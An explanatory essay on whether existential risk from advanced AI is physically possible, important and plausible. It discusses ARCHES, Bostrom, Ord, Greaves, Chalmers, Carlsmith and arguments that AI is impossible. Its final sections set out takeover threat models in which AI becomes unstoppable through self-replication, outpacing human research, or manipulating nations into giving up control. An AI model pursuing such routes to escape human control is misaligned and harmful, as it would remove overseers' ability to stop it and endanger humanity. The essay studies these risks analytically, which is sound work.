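# Existential Risk from Advanced AI: Whether It Is Physically Possible, How Important It Would Be, and Whether It Is Plausible This Century

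## The three claims and what their terms mean

Existential risk from advanced AI is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Advanced" AI means systems that match or exceed the best humans at tasks that confer great power, such as research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues for studying such risks on the grounds that they are "physically possible, very important if they occur, and plausible within this century". These three claims call for different kinds of evidence. Physics and computer science bear on the possibility, ethics on the importance, and forecasting on the plausibility.

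Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" of the purpose they have put into it. Most people met the idea only in science fiction until 30 May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

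Critch and Krueger offer less support for their sentence than its confidence might suggest, and they are open about it. Their preface states that they do not aim to make the case for existential risk from AI "as a likely eventuality". They wrote for researchers who already worried about the problem and wanted to know what technical work might help. For support, they refer readers to a short section on motivation, which begins with natural hazards. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so a natural extinction in the next one is unlikely. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts it at 1/(n + 2) after n trials without the event, which is just under 1% for n = 100. If humanity does die out within a century, then, the cause will almost certainly be something humans did, and Critch and Krueger list AI as a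 candidate, along with bio-terrorism, climate change and nuclear winter.

This reasoning supports only a conditional claim. It includes no estimate of how likely a man-made extinction is, or of AI's share of that risk. In the same section, Critch and Krueger add that several kinds of AI capability might be dangerous well short of human-level intelligence, that nobody knows how fast the technology will develop, and that safe AI could help to avert other disasters. They argue for physical possibility later, in a passage on what they call prepotent AI (technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humans could not stop). They answer "probably yes" to the question of whether anyone could build such a thing in principle. They also wrote, in 2020, that the AI systems of the day were too limited to pose an existential risk, so all three claims concerned machines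 that did not yet exist.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and "endurable" loss, and a genocide is local and "terminal". Existential risks are the ones that are both global and terminal: the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later version, from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has "premature extinction" in place of annihilation and specifies potential "for desirable future development". It also divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

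- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets near the highest level of technology it could feasibly reach;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had;
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start at that level later goes irreversibly wrong.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition, the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential". He sorts the cases by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form".

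Critch and Krueger narrow their scope to extinction because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They call thinking about wider AI catastrophes "morally compelling" but say it involves a great deal of speculation. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) similarly recommends saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do, since everyone understands it. The 2023 statement, whose one-sentence form Krueger had proposed, is also limited to extinction.

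The restriction leaves out permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose for good the ability to decide their own future. Ord's locked-in dystopia is similar, but it is defined by how bad life is rather than by who decides. People who live comfortably under machine guardians they can never dismiss are disempowered, but it is not obvious that they have suffered an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. Bostrom does give a reason to think they probably have. Humanity may now be badly wrong about what is worth wanting, so it is very valuable to keep the ability to find out and change course, and these people have lost that ability even though their lives are pleasant.

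Including disempowerment makes the catastrophe easier to bring about, since it doesn't require killing the last survivors on remote islands, and the probability of "extinction or disempowerment" is at least as high as that of extinction alone. The broader definition also lacks the concreteness that Critch and Krueger wanted. Anyone could in principle check whether humans still exist, but calling a loss of control permanent requires a prediction about the whole of the future, and calling it catastrophic requires a value judgement. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities for "existential catastrophe" from AI solely because they define the term differently.

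### Three test cases

Suppose that a war fought with AI weapons destroys industrial civilisation, and some forty generations live in poverty during the 1,000 years it takes to rebuild. On the standard definitions, this is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom in 2002 classed transitory dark ages as endurable, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, though he cautioned that endurable does not mean acceptable. Ord likewise excludes "new dark ages". Such a setback is excluded because it is short compared with the time remaining. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a thousand years is a millionth of that time.

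Nobody living through the collapse knows that it will last only a thousand years. According to *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), the central choice in defining "existential catastrophe" is whether to judge an event *ex post*, by the loss it turned out to cause, or *ex ante*, by the loss one should have expected at the time. Judged ex post, the collapse was never an existential catastrophe, because recovery came. Judged ex ante, it was one if the survivors had, say, a 1 in 20 chance of ever rebuilding. Their success was then an equally large stroke of luck, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

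A stable world dictatorship is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption rather than the takeover, even though humanity had lost most of what it had to lose once the regime was secure. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover. They then alter the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escape, and it is no longer clear whether the takeover meets his definition. People worried about existential risk plainly want to prevent such a takeover, but if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible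 futures, each weighted by its probability.

Greaves presses the same case with an escape chance of about 1%. One natural reading of "potential" is the value of the best future that is still possible. On that reading the dictatorship has destroyed no potential at all, because the escape, and everything good that might follow it, remains possible. Nor would anything else destroy it. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. She concludes that talk of lost potential only makes sense as talk of lost expected value. In her formula, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

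E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of a possible history, and p is the probability that the evidence supports. The terms p_C and p_X are the same probabilities on the supposition that C happens, or that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once (X). The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through immediate extinction. The fraction α sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% is also reasonable. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, the value after extinction is 0, and life under a dictatorship is worth nothing. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of full recovery then has an expected value of 1, a loss of 99, so it is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. With a 30% chance of recovery, the loss is 70, so it is an existential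 catastrophe at α = 50% but not at 90%. Greaves thinks it is fair to leave α vague because the concept itself is vague.

Greaves adds a variant that is especially relevant to AI, in which powerful AI makes a dictatorship unbreakable, but only the inner circle knows and everyone else still hopes it will end. Years later, the public finds out. Under ordinary conditional probability, the discovery seems to be an existential catastrophe, because learning of it sharply lowers the expected value of the future. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. On this approach, the catastrophe happened at the takeover. By the same reasoning, humans could permanently lose control to AI systems well before anyone noticed.

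In the last case, AI systems replace humanity and go on to build a flourishing civilisation. Critch and Krueger count this as extinction whatever the AI systems build. They mention a possible exception, in which humanity dies out willingly, but set it aside. For Bostrom it may not be a catastrophe, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He doesn't think the biological species necessarily coincides with what people have reason to value. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage in which Ord also defines "humanity" broadly, so that it includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans somehow give rise to.

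Much then depends on what "flourishing" means. Bostrom describes a rich and capable civilisation run by machines that are not conscious, with nobody there to enjoy it, and classes it as a flawed realisation. Greaves would call the replacement harmless only if the successors were both intelligent and sentient, though she allows an exception because machines that feel nothing might still create great numbers of beings who live well. Whether AI systems could have lives that matter morally is also disputed. It is simpler to count human extinction as an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it, which separates whether it will happen from how bad it would be. But badness is then no longer part of the definition, so the claim that existential catastrophes are "very important" needs an argument.

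### Senses of "possible" and "plausible"

People arguing about AI often switch between several meanings of "possible". An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. For example, an AI that sends orders to distant spacecraft faster than light is logically possible, but not physically possible, because relativity forbids it.

An outcome is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone can or will bring it about. This can be a very weak condition. For example, the laws of nature allow cosmic rays to flip exactly the bits in a computer's memory that would turn a poor chess program into a champion. The condition still matters somewhat in an argument about AI, because showing that the laws of nature keep machines below human ability would remove much of the case for concern.

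Something is technically feasible at a given time if people could build it with the knowledge, materials and money they have then. A machine that converses fluently on almost any subject was as physically possible in 1951, when Turing was writing, as it is today, but no engineer of the time could have built one. People who call dangerous AI "impossible" often mean that it is not feasible yet, which may change as engineering advances.

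"Plausible" means likely enough, on present evidence, to count in decisions. A plausible event is more than merely possible, but it need not be more likely than not. For instance, it is plausible that a developer will release an AI system without recognising that it has a harmful ability, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that Critch and Krueger list. Testers often miss faults in complicated software, and a sensible company allows for this without needing to know exactly how likely it is. A probability is a number, such as the 5% that the median respondent in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome from machines that outperform humans at every task.

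Bostrom uses probability in the epistemic sense, as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. An event can have an epistemic probability above zero even if it could never have happened. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later showed that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some chance of it. Calling AI an existential risk in this sense therefore does not imply that AI could physically destroy humanity, which is Critch and Krueger's first claim.

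One worry about the epistemic sense is that it lets in every disaster nobody has disproved. In Bostrom's example, an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He concludes that people should stay out only when the expected harm of going in is greater than the expected benefit, and to judge that they need at least a rough idea of how common lions are. Greaves similarly argues that, for her purposes, the distinction between "bare" and "live" possibilities has to depend on how large the probabilities are. If she is right, showing that an AI catastrophe is plausible requires positive reasons to think its probability is more than negligible, not just a failure to rule it out. How far above negligible the probability must be depends on what is at stake.

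### How the claims combine

None of the three claims is enough by itself to make a risk a priority. The chess champion made by cosmic rays is physically possible but doesn't deserve attention. "Very important if they occur" is a conditional that is equally true of an invasion by hostile aliens. A plausible event may be too trivial to matter. Expected loss combines the three claims by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be. Physical possibility affects the probability, which is zero for anything known to be impossible.

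A hypothetical industrial chemical has a 10% chance of killing 1 million people, so its expected toll is 100,000 deaths. A hypothetical AI system might kill everyone, about 8 billion people. A physicist argues that no machine could do this, and after checking the argument you are 95% confident that it is sound. If it is unsound, you think the chance of the catastrophe is 2%. The overall probability is then 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, and the expected toll is 8 million deaths, eighty times that of the chemical.

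The example counts only people alive now and treats all deaths as equal. It ranks the hazards by size, not by priority for action. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a risk is more serious, other things equal, when human action can substantially change its probability. An AI hazard that nobody knew how to reduce might deserve less money than a chemical with a cheap substitute.

The result also depends heavily on the figure that is hardest to justify, the chance of catastrophe if the physicist is wrong. If that chance is 0.002% instead of 2%, the expected toll falls to 8,000 deaths and the chemical becomes the larger problem by a factor of more than twelve.

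## Whether machines can physically surpass human abilities

Human intelligence comes from a physical object, the brain, so the laws of nature must allow physical objects that intelligent. Nothing suggests that the brain is the most capable object they allow. Critch and Krueger make this point by asking why humans, as a product of random evolution, should be "physically unsurpassable in our ability to control our physical environment". Their argument answers one reason for thinking that AI could never endanger humanity, which is that no machine could match a human mind.

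The existence of human brains is stronger evidence that machines can match human abilities than that they can surpass them. The case for surpassing them rests on how brains evolved. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors leave descendants, which for most of history had little to do with designing machines or proving theorems. A brain also has to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and run on the food its owner can find. Engineers face none of these restrictions, so it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had produced the best possible design. Computers have long beaten everyone at a few tasks, including arithmetic and chess.

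### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the reasoning into steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

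1. Someone will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue. No defeater affects whether superintelligence is physically possible. If every government permanently banned AI research, superintelligence might never exist, but the laws of nature would still allow it.

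Chalmers's argument for human-level AI starts from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate this machine, and that an emulation would count as AI. In support, he points out that every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and that a computer can in principle simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as anyone likes.

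A dualist in the tradition of Descartes would deny that the brain is a machine, because a non-physical mind helps to control it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in ways that nobody could imitate, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Other philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, accept that people might emulate a brain but deny that the result would have a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That seems right for assessing danger, since a working weapon designed by a machine would do the same harm whether or not the machine understood what it was doing.

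Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to do the same, and much faster. But evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Human existence is weak evidence against this, because however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, only a species in which it did evolve could consider the question. This objection concerns how hard AI is to build rather than whether it is physically possible, since even a very lucky process obeys the laws of nature.

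The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Neither is emulation, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and expects emulations to help researchers find such methods. He does not find it very plausible that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to run out at exactly the human level. Either claim would be a reason to reject the step from AI to AI+.

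Even brain emulations might surpass people in practice. An emulation that ran at 1,000 times the speed of a brain would do a year's work in under nine hours. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so this would not yet be AI+ by his definition. But a team of emulated hackers working at that speed would still be a greater threat to its targets than a similar human team.

The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.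 But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off only about 21% above where it began. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, though he thinks the thesis has some plausibility. He adds that the result depends on the scale, since an explosion on one measure of intelligence may look like slow growth on a logarithmic version of it.

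Critch and Krueger's claim requires much less than this. A machine would only have to outperform people at enough of the tasks that confer power, and humans might build such a machine without any chain of self-improvement.

### Physical limits on computation

Physical limits could still prevent machines from matching human abilities if doing what a brain does took an impossible amount of hardware. Carlsmith (2020) investigated this question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second, and consulted more than 30 experts. One of his methods was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and their connections in enough detail. Another was to take a part that machines can already roughly imitate, such as the retina, and scale up the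 computation it needs to the size of the whole brain.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would do, and gives a probability of less than 10% that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. For comparison, one V100, a processor widely used in AI at the time, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The Fugaku supercomputer reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ for around $1 billion. Simple division gives the hardware that each estimate implies at 2020 prices:

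| Computation to match a brain | Hardware in 2020 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | a tenth of a V100 | $1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10 V100s | $100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,000 V100s | $10 million |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2,500 Fugakus | $2.5 trillion |

The range is huge, and Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, partly because neuroscientists still know little about how the brain processes information. The costs also leave out memory and the links between processors, which are often the bottleneck. But on every estimate except the last, enough raw computing power to match a brain already existed in 2020.

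Carlsmith also used thermodynamics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the brain runs on about 20 watts, it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain performs no more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive, because some kinds of computation could in theory erase nothing and avoid the limit, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than such bounds suggest.

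Landauer's principle also applies to computers, but they could become far more efficient before reaching its limit. Suppose that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. A machine that did this on 20 watts would use 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, nearly 7 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the laws of physics would allow a machine several thousand times as efficient. Machines can also use more than 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 5 million brains.

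Machines also have an advantage in signal speed. A nerve impulse travels as charged atoms cross the cell membrane at successive points along the fibre, and even in the fastest fibres it moves at only about 100 metres per second. Light in an optical cable travels at about 200 million metres per second. A computer 200 kilometres across could therefore send a signal from end to end in a millisecond, the time the fastest nerve impulse takes to cross 10 centimetres of brain.

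These figures describe hardware, and Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processed information.

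Machine learning can produce software that nobody knows how to write, by automatically adjusting a program until it performs well on examples. This training takes more computation than running the finished program. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition program needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. So a computer powerful enough to run a human-level AI may be far too weak to train one. Limited resources for training could delay AI for a long time, but they don't make it physically impossible.

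### Arguments for impossibility

Some critics have tried to show that the missing software could never exist or that nobody could ever find it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts doubts about today's language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Some skeptics argue that what the mind does is uncomputable, and others that computing it would take too long, that no machine could learn it from data, that the models cannot represent it, or that computation is the wrong kind of process for it. The older arguments against thinking machines fall into much the same groups.

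The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument from uncomputability in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose consequences a computer could list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that in effect states "these axioms do not prove G". If the axioms proved G, they would contradict themselves. Since they are consistent, they don't prove G, so G is true. A computer that reasons only from these axioms can never prove G, but a human mathematician can apparently see that it is true. Lucas concluded that the mathematician is not that computer, or any other, because the same argument applies to every computer.

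The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To show that G is true without that condition, the mathematician would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this for axioms complicated enough to capture everything a human mind can do. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so a computer that reasoned exactly like a person might not be consistent.

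Chalmers adds that even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers, an artificial mind need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. If so, people might one day build other mechanisms that use the same processes. The supposed human advantage is also very narrow, since a machine that could never prove its own Gödel sentence might still be better than anyone at breaking into a bank.

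In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends the thesis of their earlier book, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the brain's complexity that artificial general intelligence is impossible, not just distant or difficult. In their view, engineers could produce artificial general intelligence only by modelling complex systems, which mathematics cannot do adequately. Complex systems such as brains and societies have many parts that keep changing one another's behaviour, and small errors in a model of them can quickly grow into large ones.

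The essay responds to the objection that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical systems and computers can simulate any physical system. A family of theorems supports this objection by showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So does the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical process. Neither quite settles the matter, because the theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists but don't show how to find it, and the principle is a claim about physics that critics can dispute.

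A better reply is that engineers don't have to model a brain accurately to build something equally capable. No forecaster can predict the weather on a particular day next year, but a simulation can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an artificial mind would not have to predict any actual person's next thought, and Chalmers's emulations only have to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a model of it, and some successful AI systems contain no model of the human mind. The company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, by having it play about 5 million games against itself. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that Go has fixed rules, unlike science and war. AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't prove that training will work everywhere, but it does undermine the assumption that engineers must model intelligence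 before they can produce it.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical of these arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thought may be a form of computation and that machines with human-like minds are possible in principle. But they claim to prove that producing such a machine by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the task that nobody could ever supply them.

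They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation, s, with something that a human might do in it. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and has to find a program A, within a fixed limit on length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of available behaviours and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance of success by guessing. Describing a situation takes n bits. The margin over guessing, ε(n), may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. This requirement is very weak. If there are two behaviours, only one of which is human-like, and n is 100, a margin of 1/n would require the program to be right just 51% of the time. The method also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

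The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a stream of examples, each a string of bits followed by a one-bit answer. They promise that either some short, fast program predicts the answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable in general. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could run it on the stream several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them clearly beat chance, you would know that a perfect program existed, and if they all failed, you could be fairly confident that there was none. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next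 few decades will be at best "decoys" that only seem human-like.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the proof's flaw to the source of its examples. The examples in the story about Dr. Ingenia come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose answers are scrambled like a cryptographic code. The proof therefore shows only that no method learns quickly from every source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, so a method that fails on scrambled codes might do well on them.

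To show that van Rooij and colleagues' proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same steps then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which machines learned to do in 2012. They would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mathematics doesn't depend on how narrow the task is, so objecting that labelling photographs is narrower than human thought wouldn't rescue the proof.

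Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. Someone might still find a better proof, but it would need to define "human-like" behaviour precisely and account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method good at some kinds of pattern and bad at others. Even a sound proof would only apply to learning to imitate people. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human player without copying human games. Machines that resembled people very little might likewise surpass them at research or hacking.

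### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Chalmers's definitions place mice, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and many critics doubt that such a scale exists. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but its definitions assume that intelligence can be measured. Many psychologists believe that a general factor, known as *g*, underlies people's performance on many mental tasks, while others dismiss it as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, machines may not share it. For example, a top human chess player can also cook a meal and follow a conversation, but a chess program cannot do either.

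*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes the objection further by arguing that a system can be generally intelligent only relative to a particular mix of tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources. A small change in the mix can mean that the system no longer qualifies. The paper also argues that no computable procedure could certify general intelligence correctly in every case. An AI system therefore couldn't certify itself, which would rule out any self-improvement scheme that depended on such certificates. But there is no obvious reason why self-improvement should depend on them. Evolution produced human brains without certifying anything, and software companies improve their products using imperfect tests.

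Chalmers restates his argument without using the notion of intelligence. He needs an ability, G, that people can build systems to have more of than they do themselves. Systems with more G must also be proportionately better at building systems with G. G might be programming ability. He also needs an ability that people care about, H, such as skill at some kind of reasoning, which reaches any given level once G is high enough. If there are such abilities, G will grow far beyond human levels and H will grow with it, unless something prevents this. Chalmers admits that how closely different abilities go together is an open question, but he thinks it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with G than that happiness would.

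The argument that AI could be dangerous doesn't depend on a single scale either. Critch and Krueger deliberately start from particular abilities rather than from superintelligence. An AI system that was better than every human at hacking could do a great deal of damage even if it was bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry or giving cooking advice.

Without a common scale, though, we have to judge separately for each ability whether machines could surpass humans, and some abilities have a ceiling. No machine could beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because a careful adult can always force a draw. Long-range weather forecasting is also limited, because tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. The ceiling on persuasion is hard to locate, since some people will not change their minds whatever anyone tells them. In science and engineering,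 the best humans still make discoveries that equally brilliant predecessors missed, which suggests that much is left for a more capable mind to find.

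## Whether advanced AI could physically cause human extinction or permanent loss of control

A machine could outperform everyone at research or hacking and still pose no threat to humanity, as long as people could switch it off or undo the damage. Critch and Krueger therefore base their case on prepotent AI. In their full definition, deploying such a system would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

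- the change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions;
- no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should.

A computer worm that nobody could remove, but that only slowed every computer by 1%, would not be prepotent because it would not change the Earth very much. AI that automated nearly all farming might change the Earth enormously, but it would not be prepotent either if governments could still withdraw it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the term "transformative AI" for roughly any AI with that much impact, whether or not it can be stopped.

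Critch and Krueger do not count redirecting a change as stopping it, so people might keep some influence over prepotent AI. For instance, people might be unable to shut down a network of automated factories but still able to steer it towards deserts and away from farmland. A "system" can be any collection of automated decision-makers, even ones that rival companies built and that do not cooperate. A system can also become prepotent after its release. For example, one group might release a powerful system that lacks some key ability, which the system then acquires from an algorithm that another group publishes. Neither group would have done anything to make prepotent AI safe, because neither set out to build it.

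### Capabilities that could make AI unstoppable

Critch and Krueger suggest three capabilities, any of which might make an AI system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. Such a system might design other prepotent systems, or expand its own laboratories and factories until people could no more stop them than wild animals can stop human industry.

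An AI system might also copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too fast for anyone to intervene, much as a virus can kill a large organism by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus doesn't need to be more intelligent than its host, only to get past the immune system. The speed this would require depends on how quickly people respond. If the number of machines doubles every month, it grows about a thousandfold in ten months. A government that notices them at a thousandth of their final number and takes two years to act would be far too late. If the number doubles every five years, the same growth takes fifty years.

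The remaining capability is social acumen, the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to the words of one highly influential person at a time of political unrest. The example shows that words can mobilize armies and bureaucracies, but Hitler's influence had limits, since other countries' armies defeated him after only 12 years in power. An AI system that relied on persuasion alone would need to win over its potential opponents as well as its followers.

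None of these capabilities amounts to superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence might well be enough to endanger humanity, but they avoid relying on it because a system could be dangerous without most of the skills in the definition, as the virus is. They also think Bostrom's arguments that superintelligence would be unstoppable depend on it behaving roughly like a rational agent, which their own argument doesn't require. So someone who doubts that machines will ever have general intelligence still has to explain why no machine could replicate too fast or persuade too well.

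### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger argue that an unstoppable change to the Earth would probably be fatal to humans unless people worked to prevent that, because humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water and complex food, and they need air pressure, temperature and radiation to stay within certain limits. Machines need much less, and some already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, where a person would need machines to stay alive.

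Many kinds of change, if they continued for long enough, would eventually violate one of these requirements. Critch and Krueger admit that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but humans die out if even one of the many requirements fails. Suppose that there are 20 and that an unstoppable change has a 5% chance of violating each, independently of the others. The chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If careful design cuts the chance of each violation to 0.1%, the chance of extinction falls to about 2%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the risk depends on the care that people take. The failures might not be independent, since a system built to preserve human life might protect all 20 requirements at once.

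Growth alone could be fatal, even if nobody intended harm, because of the heat it would release. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If machines powered by nuclear fusion released as much heat as the planet absorbs in sunlight, the Earth would have to give off twice as much heat as it does now. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the average surface temperature would have to rise by about 19%, from 288 kelvin to about 342 (69 °C), which is too hot for people to live outdoors or grow food. Starting from humanity's present energy use, the machines would reach this point in fewer than 13 doublings. Prepotence matters to the argument because owners who could switch the system off would presumably do so before then.

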